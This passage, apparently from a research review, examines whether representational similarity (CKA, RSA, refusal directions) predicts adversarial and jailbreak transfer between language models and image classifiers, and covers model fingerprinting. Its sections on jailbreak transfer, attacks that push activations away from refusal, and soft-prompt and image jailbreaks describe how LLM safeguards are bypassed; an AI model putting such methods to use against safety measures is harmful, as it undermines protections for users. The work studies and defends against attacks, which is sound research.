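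The source model's family made little difference to an attack's success rate. Attacks made on other Mistral models succeeded against Mistral targets 48% of the time, compared with 44% for attacks made on the Llama, Qwen and Yi models. Against Llama targets, attacks from the same family succeeded 8% of the time and attacks from Mistral models 9%. If similarity had no effect, and every attack succeeded 48% of the time against Mistral models and 8% against all others, a pair of one Mistral model and one other model would average 28% across both directions, close to the observed 27%.

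Grouping alone can also produce a large correlation. If all 15 Mistral pairs ranked above the other 11 within-family pairs on both similarity and transfer, with no relation inside either group, Spearman's coefficient would be 0.73. The coefficient for CKA is higher, at 0.91, so some relation may remain inside the families. But every Mistral pair has a CKA of 1.00 to two decimal places, so the ranking among these pairs depends on differences of less than 0.01.

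Within model families, the correlation between RSA similarity and transfer rate is about 0.3 among the Llama pairs and 0.6 among the Mistral pairs. The Mistral figure depends mostly on one model, Solar, which is the least similar to the others in its family and the hardest target of the six Mistral models. Without Solar, the correlation is about 0.1.

The best evidence that similarity affects transfer comes from a single pair, Starling and OpenChat. Their RSA rounds to 1.00, and attacks transferred between them 73% and 78% of the time. Attacks from their other Mistral relatives succeeded on them only 44% and 50% of the time. Nearly identical models seem to share more jailbreaks, which fits Angell and colleagues' finding that very similar pairs never had weak transfer.

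Hermes-2, another Mistral model, is highly similar to its relatives, but their attacks succeeded on it only 11% to 18% of the time, while its own attacks succeeded on one of them 75% of the time. Wertheizer and colleagues left it out of the main analysis because this asymmetry was unrelated to similarity and added noise. Including it lowers the within-family correlation for CKA from 0.91 to 0.78. Excluding a model because its transfer rates don't follow its similarity makes the remaining correlation less informative.

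The team also used the similarity scores to help decide which models belonged to each family. They placed Baichuan2 with the Llama models because its representations were similar to theirs, although it isn't derived from Llama, and left out Gemma and DeepSeek because they didn't resemble their nominal groups. A better analysis would take one target at a time and test whether attacks from more similar sources succeed more often, so that differences in the targets' resistance could not affect the result.

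### Training representations apart

Wertheizer and colleagues also tested their causal claim by training models to be less similar. Their method, AnchorRep, trains a model to have lower CKA with a frozen anchor model on harmful prompts. Across 2,000 attacks made on 20 source models, AnchorRep cut the success rate on Mistral from 36% to 1.1%. It also brought the rates on four other models to about 1% or less, though they started at 5% or less.

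The training objective has four terms besides the CKA term. One pushes the model's representations of harmful prompts towards those associated with refusal, and another trains it on examples of refusals. The other two keep its representations and outputs on other prompts close to the original model's. To isolate the CKA term's effect, the team varied the weight of that term when training Mistral and left the other terms unchanged. The last column of the table shows how often the model refused harmless prompts that look harmful. The original Mistral refused 22% of them.

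| Weight on the CKA term | CKA with the anchor on harmful prompts | Transfer rate | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.58 | 0.0% | 55% |
| 0.18 | 0.54 | 0.0% | 99% |
| 0.7 (chosen version) | 0.28 | 1.1% | 26% |
| 1.4 | 0.20 | 0.5% | 71% |

Transfer disappeared without the CKA term, even though CKA was still 0.58. The version with the chosen CKA weight had half that CKA and slightly more transfer. The other terms are therefore enough to stop the attacks, probably because they train the model to refuse. With the chosen weight, the model refuses far fewer harmless prompts, which is useful in a defence but doesn't show that lower similarity reduces transfer.

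The team reports that the CKA term alone also brings attack success close to zero, but at that strength it damages the model's answers to harmless prompts. A model that no longer answers properly can't give useful harmful answers either, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of similarity.

Moving Mistral away from one anchor model, Qwen-1.5 7B, also weakened attacks made on other models. The success rate fell from 47% to 1% for attacks made on the anchor, from 77% to 3% for those made on the original Mistral, and from about a third to 1% for those made on the other 18 models. If transfer depended on how closely the target resembled each source, mainly the attacks made on the anchor should have weakened. Wertheizer and colleagues attribute the result to training that removes a direction all the models share. A simpler explanation is that the model became harder to jailbreak in general.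 Attacks made directly on the defended models also succeeded less often in 21 of 25 combinations of model and attack.

A fairer test would compare two versions of the target on which direct attacks succeed equally often, but which differ in their CKA with a source model. If similarity matters, attacks from that source should work better on the version with the higher CKA.

### Predictors within a single model

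In *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) examined the target model's response to each prompt to look for the causes of transfer. They made 10,000 attack strings for each of four models. Most of their analysis concerns transfer within a model, where a string made for one harmful request also works on another.

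Their main measurements use the refusal direction, which is the average activation for harmful prompts minus the average for harmless ones. Earlier work had found that adding this direction to a model's activations makes it refuse harmless requests, and that removing it makes the model refuse less. Ball and colleagues measured how far each request lies along the direction, how far an attack string pushes the activations back along it, and how far the string moves them in all other directions. They then used a regression to predict success for 990,000 combinations of request and string in each model:

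| Measurement | Qwen 2.5 | Vicuna | Llama 2 | Llama 3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request's position along the refusal direction | −1.29 | −4.85 | −1.38 | −0.18 |
| Push away from refusal | 3.05 | 3.45 | 3.61 | 1.06 |
| Shift in other directions | 0.29 | −0.78 | −0.28 | 0.53 |

Each number is the change in the log odds of success when the measurement rises by one standard deviation. A value of 1.06 multiplies the odds by about 2.9, and 3.05 multiplies them by about 21. All the effects were statistically significant except the −0.18 for Llama 3.2. The push away from refusal was the strongest predictor in every model but Vicuna. Similarity in meaning between the original request and the new one accounted for at most 5% of the variance.

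The strength of the push measures a change inside the target shortly before it complies, so its link to compliance is partly expected. It helps to explain how a successful attack works, but it can't be measured until someone runs the prompt on the target. CKA and neighbour overlap can be computed without an attack, so they are more useful for prediction if their relation to transfer holds.

Ball and colleagues also tested transfer between Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5. Attacks made on Llama 3.2, which is harder to jailbreak, worked better on Qwen than attacks made on Qwen worked on Llama. The push away from refusal again predicted success from Llama to Qwen, with a coefficient of 1.34, but successes from Qwen to Llama were too rare to establish any effect.

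If refusal depends largely on one direction, an index of overall geometry can easily miss a difference that matters for transfer. Neighbour overlap on harmless prompts may barely reflect that direction, and CKA gives it little weight unless it has high variance. One could instead measure how far each harmful request lies along each model's own refusal direction, with and without an attack, and correlate the changes between models. This would compare only the part of the representation known to affect refusal, and the models wouldn't need the same number of neurons.

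## Shared training data and common descent

Language models from the same family tend to have similar representations and to be vulnerable to the same jailbreaks, but they also often share training data or descend from the same model. The same may be true of image classifiers. If shared data raises both adversarial transfer and representational similarity, the two will correlate even if neither affects the other.

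Suppose data overlap correlates at 0.8 with transfer and at 0.6 with CKA, and nothing else connects the two scores. If the relations are linear, transfer and CKA will correlate at 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48, which could easily be mistaken for a direct link. How seriously to take a correlation between them therefore depends on how strongly shared data affects each score.

### Shared examples and shared tasks

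Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models*, varied the overlap directly instead of comparing existing networks. They built pairs of training sets that share a chosen proportion α of their examples, trained a network on each set, and measured CKA between the two networks. At α = 0 the sets share no examples but still come from the same source, so even the lowest setting doesn't compare unrelated networks.

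The team tried this with ResNet-18 classifiers, variational autoencoders (networks that compress an image into a short vector and reconstruct it) and nanoGPT, a small language model. CKA generally rose with α, with some exceptions, both on data like the training examples and on unfamiliar data. The unfamiliar data matters because two networks could respond alike to images that both had memorised and still differ on everything else.

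Networks can also share a task without sharing examples, or share examples without sharing a task. Huh and colleagues argued that networks become alike because they learn to solve the same problems. To test this, Li and colleagues made ColorShapeDigit800K, a set of synthetic images that vary in colour, shape and digit. The images stay fixed while the labels change, so one network might learn to name colours and another to name colours and shapes. Greater task overlap also went with higher CKA, and the effect was strongest when combined with greater data overlap.

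The idealised example of the four animal pictures shows how much a difference in task can matter. A network with only a species neuron and a network with only a colour neuron have a CKA of 0, although both saw the same pictures. If species and colour depend on different pixels, an attack on the first network would leave the second network's answer unchanged, so the transfer rate would also be 0.

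*Causes and Consequences of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models*, a later version that Vu, Li and colleagues presented at ICML in 2026, extends the experiments to diffusion models, which generate images, and to large language models. The trends were clear for image and text classification but weaker for text generation. One possible reason is that two large samples of text use many of the same words, grammar and stock phrases even if they share no documents, so raising α would add little to what they have in common.

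The 2026 version adds an analysis of transfer. It reports that vision models with more similar representations are more vulnerable to each other's adversarial examples, a link that Klause and Bunzel did not find among the torchvision networks. A plausible reason is that the torchvision networks all learned the same ImageNet classes but had very different designs and sizes, while an experiment on overlap can produce large differences in similarity without changing the design.

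This association could still have a common cause. If the pairs differ in how much training data they share, more overlap could raise similarity and transfer separately. One could test this by training many pairs with different seeds at each level of overlap, then correlating CKA with transfer within each level. But pairs with the same overlap will probably have similar CKA scores, and a narrow range weakens a correlation. If the correlation over all pairs is 0.8 and the spread of CKA within a level is 30% of the full spread, the formula for restricted ranges gives an expected correlation of only 0.37. A weak correlation within each level would therefore not prove that overlap explains the whole association, unless the number of pairs was large.

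### The same images, new images and other distributions

Transfer between networks trained on identical images is the upper reference point. Under SAT, about two thirds of adversarial examples transferred between ResNet-50s that differed only in their random seed. Szegedy's and Demontis's teams trained networks on separate sets of images from the same collection and found that the networks still shared adversarial examples. They did not measure how much more the networks would have shared if trained on the same images.

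The most direct test is *Adversarial Transfer Attacks With Unknown Data and Class Overlap* (Richards, Nguyen and colleagues, 2021), though it is several years old and uses fairly small ResNets. The source and target networks always had the same architecture, and each learned half of the classes in a dataset, such as 50 of the 100 in CIFAR-100. A grid of experiments varied how many classes the two networks shared and what percentage of the training images they shared within those classes (0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%). The size of the training sets stayed constant.

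They attacked the source with PGD and measured the drop in the target's accuracy, in percentage points, on test images from the shared classes. They trained every combination five times and averaged the results. The table gives the correlation of this drop with each kind of overlap. Mini-ImageNet is a smaller version of ImageNet with 100 classes.

| Dataset | Architecture | Correlation with shared images | Correlation with shared classes |
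|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | ResNet-18 | 0.32 | 0.82 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-50 | −0.43 | 0.66 |
| CIFAR-100 | Wide ResNet-50 | 0.81 | −0.31 |
| Mini-ImageNet | ResNet-18 | 0.82 | 0.22 |

On the two datasets with 100 classes, transfer rose strongly as the networks shared more training images. On CIFAR-10 it fell, and attacks transferred better between networks trained on entirely different images than between networks trained on the same ones. Richards and colleagues conclude that attack success doesn't follow overlap as expected and that the pattern depends on the dataset.

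That conclusion may be too strong for the two small datasets. The CIFAR-100 grid has 25 combinations, and a correlation beyond ±0.40 occurs by chance about one time in twenty with that many points. If the other grids are the same size, the Fashion-MNIST correlation for shared images is inside that range and the CIFAR-10 correlation is barely outside it. The combinations also vary in both classes and images, so a strong effect of classes adds scatter to the correlation with images.

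The percentages of shared images also refer only to the shared classes, so the same percentage can represent different fractions of the training set in different parts of the grid. If two CIFAR-100 networks have 2 of their 50 classes in common and share every image in those classes, they share only 4% of their training images. But the test images come from the same 2 classes, so the shared images may matter more than one would expect from 4%.

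The attack is another reason for caution. Its budget was 0.3, which is about 76/255 if pixel values run from 0 to 1. That is nearly five times the 16/255 typical of the larger budgets in other studies, and it may be enough to hide differences between networks. Richards's team also ran PGD for 1,000 steps, which may fit the perturbations more closely to the source network, though they found that 100 steps were enough in most cases.

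On both CIFAR-100 and Mini-ImageNet, the five runs of each combination of class and image overlap differed more as class overlap fell. On Mini-ImageNet, attacks between networks that shared half their classes and three quarters of the images lowered accuracy by 35 points, more than in any neighbouring combination, including those with greater overlap.

Adversarial training did not help as expected either. When both networks had trained on one-step adversarial examples, the target was sometimes up to 5.9 points less accurate under a transferred attack than a target without adversarial training. This loss grew as the networks shared fewer classes and was almost unrelated to the share of images they had in common. Richards and colleagues suggest that adversarial training overfits to attacks made with the same classes. Part of the loss could also arise because adversarial training usually lowers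 accuracy on ordinary images, which often leaves a network less accurate under attack as well.

### An attack that removes the effect of classes

An untargeted attack pushes an image towards whichever wrong label is easiest to reach in the source network. If that network has classes for both beagles and terriers, the easiest way to make it misclassify a beagle may be to shift the picture slightly towards a terrier. This shift has little effect on a target network with no terrier class. The attack's success then depends on which classes the two networks share, even if their features are similar.

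Richards and colleagues changed PGD to avoid this. At each step they compute the perturbation 100 times, each time hiding a different random selection of the source's class scores, and average the results. No single wrong class is available every time, so the averaged perturbation has to work across many of them.

With this masked attack, the number of shared classes made almost no difference on CIFAR-100 and Mini-ImageNet, and success rose steadily with the proportion of shared images. A partial test on ImageNet, with 2, 50 or 100 shared classes, showed the same general trend but with more scatter, because the team could run each combination only once. Since the networks were no more alike than before, the erratic pattern under ordinary PGD was at least partly a product of the attack.

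When an attack doesn't depend on particular labels, its transfer rate rises with the amount of training data the networks share, and so does CKA in the experiments of Li and colleagues. Shared data is therefore a likely common cause of high transfer and high CKA wherever the networks in a sample differ in how much data they share. It can't explain much when every network trained on the same images, as in most comparisons of ImageNet classifiers. Any link between transfer and CKA in those comparisons has to come from design, training method or chance.

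### Transfer without any shared labels

The ordinary transfer rate is undefined if the source and target networks have no class in common. SAT, for instance, uses only images that both networks classify correctly, and in this case there are none. *Can Targeted Adversarial Examples Transfer When the Source and Target Models Have No Label Space Overlap?* (Inkawhich et al., 2021) nevertheless demonstrates targeted attacks that work in this setting.

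Inkawhich and colleagues use proxy classes. To make the target predict a class that the source wasn't trained on, the attacker picks a related class that the source was trained on and moves the image towards that. For example, an attacker who wants the target to predict "tractor" might move the image towards the source's "lorry" class. The attacker can find a good proxy by giving the target images from each of the source's classes and seeing which classes it predicts. In every setting they tried, the researchers could reliably produce a variety of the target's classes. Attacks that didn't succeed outright were still useful starting points for attacks that also query the target.

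Attacks that moved the image's intermediate activations towards the proxy class seemed to work better than attacks on the source's final output. This makes sense if networks with different labels still share features. The final layer is most closely tied to the source's label list, so an attack through it relies partly on distinctions that the target doesn't make. Researchers who measured similarity with output-layer attacks alone would underestimate how much the two networks share.

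These results show that targeted transfer doesn't require shared labels, and they rule out the idea that transfer mainly measures shared labels. Training data may still matter. The attacks reached a variety of classes but not all of them, and a good proxy exists only if the two label lists are related. Success in this setting therefore measures the overlap between concepts as well as the overlap between networks.

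### Adversarial examples that only copies share

Other researchers have tried to make transfer depend as strongly as possible on descent, in order to detect stolen networks. Someone who can see only a network's outputs can copy it by using it to label images and then training a new network on those labels. The copy may have a different architecture and has none of the original's weights, so comparing weights doesn't reveal the theft.

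Lukas, Zhang and Kerschbaum (2019), in *Deep Neural Network Fingerprinting by Conferrable Adversarial Examples*, looked for adversarial examples that transfer to copies of a source network but not to networks trained independently for the same task. They call such examples conferrable. For an altered image x and a wrong label t, the score is

conferrability = T_copies(x, t) · (1 − T_independent(x, t))

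where each T is the share of networks in that group that give x the label t. An ordinary transferable example that fools every network has a score of 0, and so does one that fools only the source.

The idea depends on copies and independent networks learning from different labels, even when they train on the same images. An independent network learns from the correct labels, while a copy learns from the source's answers, including its errors, and so tends to place its decision boundaries where the source does.

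To build a fingerprint, the owner of the source network follows four steps:

1. Train 18 copies on the source's labels and 18 independent networks on the correct labels.
2. Start from ordinary images and look for perturbations that change the source's answer, get the same new answer from the copies, and avoid it in the independent networks.
3. Keep only examples with a conferrability of at least 0.95.
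4. Show the kept examples to a suspect network and count how often it gives the same label as the source.

An example passes the threshold in the third step only if it fools all 18 copies and none of the 18 independent networks. A single exception in either group lowers the score to 17/18, or 0.944, which is below the threshold.

In the fourth step, the suspect counts as a copy if it matches enough of the labels. Lukas and colleagues set this threshold by experiment at 63% of labels for a budget of 0.01 and 87% for a budget of 0.1 or a little more.

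On CIFAR-10, the method separated retrained copies from independent networks perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.0. An earlier fingerprint, IPGuard, reached 0.63. It uses adversarial examples close to the source's decision boundary but does not exclude those that transfer to independent networks. The new fingerprint also survived fine-tuning, weight removal, and copying into other architectures such as DenseNet and VGG.

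Two kinds of copy escaped detection. One was a network that the thief trained adversarially from scratch, and adversarial training limits transfer of every sort. The other was a network already trained on a small-image version of ImageNet, which then learned the source's labels on CIFAR-10 images. This copy had two ancestors, and what it inherited from the ImageNet network was apparently enough to hide its descent from the source. Descent measured by adversarial examples is therefore a matter of degree, even when a network's history is known.

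Pre-trained networks could also cause false alarms. Many developers start from the same public backbone, a large network trained once and then adapted to many tasks. Two networks adapted from one backbone may share weaknesses even though neither is a copy of the other. *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability* (2025) studies this situation from the attacker's side, testing how well attacks transfer from source networks built with different amounts of knowledge about how the target was made, including which backbone it started from. The obvious precaution when making a fingerprint is to include networks from the same backbone among the independent ones, so that selection removes adversarial examples that exploit weaknesses they all inherited.

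The distilled language models in *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* learned from their teachers' answers in a similar way.

### Comparing how outputs shift

Conferrable examples are tested by checking for a particular label, so they can't identify a copy that someone has adapted to a new task with new labels. *ModelDiff* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) solves this by comparing how far an adversarial change to the input moves each network's output, rather than which output results.

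They take n ordinary images and make an altered version of each by attacking the original network. The attack looks for large changes in the output and for variety across images. For a network f, the decision distance vector lists how far the output moves in each pair:

DDV_f = ( d(f(x₁), f(x₁′)), …, d(f(xₙ), f(xₙ′)) )

Here xᵢ is an ordinary image, xᵢ′ is its altered version, and d is the distance between two outputs. The similarity of two networks is the cosine between their vectors. Each distance compares two outputs of the same network, so the two networks can have different numbers of classes. The method needs only the outputs of the suspect network.

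Suppose the outputs of an original network move by 0.9, 0.1 and 0.6 on three pairs. The outputs of an adapted version move by 0.8, 0.2 and 0.5, and those of an unrelated network by 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2. The cosine similarity to the original's changes is 0.99 for the adapted version and 0.35 for the unrelated network.

Real unrelated networks may score much higher than that. Distances are never negative, so the cosine can't be either, and it is high when the distances in both lists stay close to a typical value. If the distances have mean m and standard deviation s and are independent between networks, the cosine is about m² / (m² + s²), which is 0.8 when s is half of m. Saliency maps have the same problem. A raw score therefore means little unless it is compared with scores for networks known to be unrelated.

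The evaluation of *ModelDiff* does make that comparison. It covers 144 pairs in which one network was derived from the other, 84 by a single method such as fine-tuning, compression or stealing, and 60 by a combination of fine-tuning and compression. The related pair scored higher than unrelated ones in 132 of the 144 cases (91.7%), which was better than baselines that compared weights, internal activations or an existing kind of fingerprint. This result isn't directly comparable with the perfect separation that Lukas and colleagues report, because the pairs here include changes of task.

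The researchers also searched 20,000 Android apps and found 35 networks that they could compare with a popular pre-trained one. The scores agreed with what the file names suggested, but file names are weak evidence of where a network came from, so this mainly shows that the method runs on real apps.

*ModelDiff* is closer to a representational index than its purpose suggests. Like RSA, it compares lists of distances between inputs, but it measures those distances at the output layer and only between each image and its altered version. It could also be applied to a hidden layer, where it would measure representational similarity on attacked images, which CKA on ordinary images leaves out.

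Later fingerprints use different inputs. *NaturalFinger* (2023) uses a generative adversarial network, which produces realistic pictures, to make fingerprints that look natural. This helps the owner because a thief who recognises altered images could refuse to answer them. One of the schemes it cites uses universal perturbations, single patterns that fool a network on many different images.

### Choosing which relation to measure

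Conferrable examples and ordinary attacks can have very different transfer rates between the same networks, and both rates can be correct. Most PGD examples transfer between ResNet-50s trained with different seeds, but a fingerprint of conferrable examples for one of those networks would contain only examples that fail on the others, so its transfer rate between them should be close to zero.

A hypothetical case shows how large an effect selection alone can have. Suppose an attack on network A produces 1,000 adversarial examples, of which 600 fool both a copy of A and an independent network, 200 fool only the copy, and 200 fool neither.

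| Examples used | Transfer to the copy | Transfer to the independent network |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 80% | 60% |
| The 200 that fool only the copy | 100% | 0% |
| The 600 that fool both | 100% | 100% |

The networks and the altered images are the same in every row. Transfer can be used to test for common descent with the examples in the second row, but with those in the third it can't distinguish a copy from an independently trained network. Real attacks can deliberately move towards either extreme. For example, an attacker who optimises against several independent networks at once is looking for examples like the 600.

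The numbers in the table are also circular, because the examples were selected using the same two networks that were then scored on them. Lukas and colleagues avoid this by selecting examples with networks they trained themselves and testing on others. Any study that chooses its attack to bring out a particular relation needs the same separation, because otherwise a high or low transfer rate could just be a result of the selection.

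If the aim is to compare network designs, an attack insensitive to descent is usually better for a comparison with CKA. An attack sensitive to descent would produce high transfer between any models in the sample that are related by fine-tuning or distillation, and those pairs would probably also have high CKA. A few groups of related models could then account for most of the correlation between transfer rate and CKA.

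## Constructed and trained cases where the measures disagree

Shared training data and common descent can raise both transfer and CKA, so a sample of real networks may make the two measures look more closely linked than they need to be. Building networks by hand shows how much the scores can differ, because one can change the representations without changing the behaviour, or the reverse.

### The same function with different representations

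*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* gives a construction in which transfer is perfect whatever happens to CKA. The first network computes f(x) = w · φ(x), where φ(x) is its representation of the input and w is a vector of readout weights. The second network multiplies the representation by an invertible matrix Q⁻¹ and the readout weights by Qᵀ:

f̃(x) = (Qᵀw) · (Q⁻¹φ(x)) = w · φ(x)

The matrices cancel for every input, including altered ones, so an adversarial image does exactly the same damage to both networks.

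Suppose φ has 100 uncorrelated features, each with variance 1. The second network stretches one of them tenfold and divides its readout weight by ten. That feature now has variance 100, and the formula for CKA in terms of principal directions gives

CKA = (99 × 1 + 1 × 100) / (√100 × √(99 × 1² + 100²)) ≈ 0.20

Stretching the feature further would bring CKA down towards 0.1. The stitching penalty would be zero in both directions.

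The existence of such a pair does not show that training would ever produce one. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, derived every solution for networks with two linear layers. In most of them, the task barely constrains the hidden representation. In one example, the network learns where items belong in a hierarchy. The team chose weights that arrange the items' hidden representations in the shape of an elephant, and the network's outputs on the training data are still the same as for any other solution.

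This freedom disappears among solutions with the lowest sum of squared weights, because the training data then determine the similarity between every pair of inputs. Two such networks can differ only by a rotation or reflection of their hidden layers, so their CKA is 1. The stretched network isn't one of these solutions. A feature with input and readout weights of 1 contributes 2 to the sum. After the stretch, its weights are 10 and 0.1, and it contributes 100.01. Weight decay, a common training penalty on squared weights, would therefore counteract the stretch.

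Braun and colleagues also found that requiring a network to withstand noise in its weights forces it towards representations that reflect its task, while requiring it to withstand noise in its input does not. The effect of input noise depends only on the function the whole network computes, which is the same however the computation is divided among the layers. Weight noise enters at each layer separately, so its effect depends on that division. Their exact results cover only linear networks, but simulations of nonlinear ones followed the same principles. Low CKA with perfect transfer is thus always possible, but ordinary training probably makes extreme cases rare.

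### Similar representations with different functions

For the opposite case, suppose networks A and B both represent an image's brightness very strongly, with variance 100, but neither uses it to classify. A classifies by a second feature, B by a third, and these have variance 1 and are independent of each other and of brightness. Then

CKA = 100² / (100² + 1²) ≈ 0.9999

If the two small features depend on different pixels, an attack on either network changes only that network's feature and not the other's answer, so transfer is zero in both directions. The networks must be solving different tasks, though, because if they classified by independent features with two equally common classes, they would agree only half the time.

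Identical representations don't guarantee transfer either. If both networks have all three features, but A's readout uses the second and B's uses the third, their attacks still don't transfer. CKA and nearest-neighbour overlap are exactly 1 in this case, and no index computed at this layer could distinguish the networks.

A milder version of this occurs in the adversarially trained ImageNet networks that Klabunde and colleagues compared. As robustness increased, the networks' representations grew more alike, but their predictions agreed less. The team first checked whether the disagreements came from images that the networks represented differently. For the most robust networks, three of the four indices, including CKA, were instead higher for images on which the predictions differed. The fourth, a nearest-neighbour index with ten neighbours, was lower for those images, but by less than one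 neighbour.

When the researchers retrained the classification layers, agreement rose even though accuracy fell, and lower accuracy usually leaves more room for disagreement. The main exception was pairs that included a ResNet-18, whose new classification layer performed poorly. The original disagreement therefore came largely from the classification layers. The researchers did not measure adversarial transfer, but their networks would suit such an experiment well, because replacing the classification layer can't change CKA at the layer before it. Any change in the transfer rate would have to come from the classification layer.

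### Attacks on internal activations

*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* also considers an attacker who adds a perturbation directly to a network's activations and then adds the same perturbation to another network's activations. Here the matrices no longer cancel. If Q is a random rotation of H dimensions, the harm to the second network divided by the harm to the first is

R = cos θ

where θ is the angle between w and its rotated version Qw. This transfer ratio has mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√H. With 512 dimensions, the standard deviation is about 0.04, and the paper's bound puts the chance of a ratio beyond ±0.2 below one in 10,000. Half the time the ratio is negative, so the attack helps the second network. The paper describes the size of the harm as falling exponentially with H, but that is true only of the probability of exceeding a fixed level. The typical size falls as 1/√H.

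CKA predicts this kind of transfer poorly. The table compares the stretched network with a randomly rotated one, assuming 100 features with equal readout weights.

| Change to the representation | Linear CKA | Transfer of altered images | Transfer ratio for activation attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| One feature stretched tenfold | 0.20 | 100% | 0.99 |
| Random rotation | 1 | 100% | Usually between −0.2 and 0.2 |

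An activation attack needs the neurons themselves to correspond, and CKA ignores exactly that.

The experiments fit this. For language models, the researchers optimised soft prompts, which are sequences of vectors that go into the model before the text and need not correspond to any words. Prompts optimised on one model almost never worked on independently developed models with the same number of dimensions, but they often worked across 13 versions of a single Llama model (the original and checkpoints from three fine-tuning runs). Among these 13 versions, the average cosine between two models' activations for the same text was above 0.9, and CKA was above 0.99. Among the independent models, the cosine was below 0.05, but CKA ranged from about 0.4 to 0.99.

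The cosine thus separates the two groups, but CKA doesn't. Some of the high CKA values may be artefacts, because the team used only 100 text samples and small samples bias linear CKA upwards. The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of geometry, because fine-tuned versions of one model have nearly the same later layers, which could help an attack transfer even if the activations matched less closely.

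The team trained ten ResNet-18 image classifiers on CIFAR-10 with different seeds. A single perturbation added to the pixels of many images worked on the other networks about as well as on its source, or slightly less well. A perturbation added to the activations of a hidden layer mostly failed on the others, though it had some success at the first layer, where the networks had probably diverged least. The perturbation budgets ranged from 0.25 to 1. If pixel values go from 0 to 1, even the smallest budget is about four times the usual 16/255, large enough for the pattern itself to look like the target class, so the pixel result is weak evidence of how similar the networks are.

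Vision-language models, which accept both images and text, are harder to fit into this scheme. Two earlier studies found that image jailbreaks don't transfer between them. The team showed that text jailbreaks can transfer, with success rates on other models from 0% to 100%. They treat an image as an attack on activations, because a small trained component called the projector converts it into vectors for the language model. When they optimised those vectors directly at the projector's output, the attacks transferred. No two models had similar image representations at that point, but models built on the same language model had similar ones again by the last layer.

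The projector may plausibly explain why the image jailbreaks fail to transfer, but both models still receive the image as input. By the paper's argument, two models that computed the same function of image and text would share every image jailbreak. The failures therefore show that the models differ in behaviour as well as geometry, since they respond differently to altered images.

### Nearly identical outputs

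The representations in the first construction differed by an invertible linear transformation. Many classifiers and language models give each input x a vector f(x) and each label y a vector g(y), and make the label's probability proportional to exp(f(x) · g(y)). If two such models give exactly the same probabilities for every input, and their vectors span the whole space, their representations can differ only by an invertible linear transformation.

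Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, prove that this breaks down when the probabilities are only nearly the same. They measure closeness by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average log ratio between the probabilities that the two models give. Their proof works as follows:

1. Take a model in which the inputs of each class form a cluster around that class's label vector.
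2. Build a second model by shuffling the label vectors and moving each cluster along with its label, so that different classes become neighbours.
3. Lengthen the label vectors in both models. Each input's most likely class takes nearly all the probability, and the models' outputs converge.

The last step doesn't change the inputs' representations, and for a suitable shuffle no linear map relates them. In a simulation, lengthening the label vectors from 3 to 18 lowered the KL divergence from 0.89 to 0.0001. The mean canonical correlation, an index that equals 1 for representations related by an invertible linear map, stayed near 0.001.

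KL divergence can miss the difference because it gives very little weight to unlikely classes. Suppose two networks both give "truck" a probability of 0.999 for some image. The first divides nearly all of the remaining 0.001 between "automobile" and "ship", and the second between "automobile" and "horse". If the first gives "horse" a probability of one in a million and the second gives "ship" the same, the KL divergence is only about 0.003.

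An adversarial attack may magnify this difference. With zₖ as the score for class k and pₖ as its probability, the input gradient of the cross-entropy loss is

∇L = Σ pₖ · (∇zₖ − ∇z_y), summed over the wrong classes k

The probabilities of the wrong classes make the gradient small, but their ratios determine its direction. FGSM and PGD ignore the gradient's size and follow its sign, so the first network's attack pushes the truck towards "automobile" and "ship", and the second's towards "automobile" and "horse". Two networks with almost the same outputs on ordinary images could therefore have poorly aligned gradients. The theorem doesn't determine how often adversarial examples would transfer between them, because it covers only inputs from the data distribution.

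Nielsen and colleagues found a similar rearrangement in trained networks. They trained ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 with two-dimensional representations. In one run, the truck cluster lay between automobiles and ships, and in another between automobiles and horses. The canonical correlation between these two runs was 0.55, although their test losses were 1.19 and 1.18. This result is weaker than the theorem because the KL divergence between the runs was about 1.1, far from zero. Two dimensions also limit how many neighbours each of the ten classes can have, and a wider layer would loosen that limit.

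To bound representational dissimilarity, the team defined another distance between output distributions, which compares log probabilities and so is sensitive to differences in the probabilities of unlikely classes. If this distance is at most ε and the representations have M dimensions, their dissimilarity is at most 2Mε on a scale where 1 is the maximum. The bound is informative only when ε is below 1/(2M), or about 0.001 for 512 dimensions. The two CIFAR-10 networks were about 1.55 apart, so the bound does not limit their dissimilarity. In small synthetic experiments, wider networks were closer by this distance and had more similar representations.

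A follow-up, *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (2026), applies the same idea to distillation. A student trained to minimise KL divergence can match its teacher's predictions without keeping the concepts that a linear classifier could recover from the teacher's representation. Students trained to match differences between the teacher's class scores preserved more of these concepts.

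### Images that separate correlated features

All the CKA scores so far were computed on ordinary inputs, which can hide large differences between networks, as they did when robust networks were stitched to ordinary networks. In *A Better Metric of Neural Network Similarity*, Jones (2022) gives the example of one network with a neuron that detects cat ears and another with one that detects cat tails. Most pictures that show a cat's ears also show its tail, so the two neurons fire together and CKA is high, though the networks rely on different parts of the image.

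If the match is perfect and each network has only its one neuron, CKA, nearest-neighbour overlap and prediction agreement are all 1, and the stitching penalty is zero. But an attack that alters only the ears does not affect the tail detector, so the transfer rate is zero. These two networks solve the same task with the same accuracy, unlike the networks that shared only brightness.

Recomputing CKA on the attacked images might not help. If the attack flips the ear neuron's value in every image, that neuron is still perfectly correlated with the tail neuron, but with the opposite sign, which does not affect CKA. An equal mix of original and attacked images would lower CKA to zero, because the attack changes the ear neuron's value but not the tail neuron's.

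In *If you've trained one you've trained them all*, Jones, Springer and colleagues (2022) break up such correlations with inverted images. They start with a seed image of one class, such as a toucan, and adjust its pixels until the network's representation of it nearly matches that of a target image from another class, such as a cat. If the network relies on tails, the result is a toucan with a cat's tail but not a cat's ears. They make many such images with one network, then use them to compute CKA between that network and another. Across nine ImageNet architectures, CKA averaged 0.67 on ordinary images and was much lower on inverted ones.

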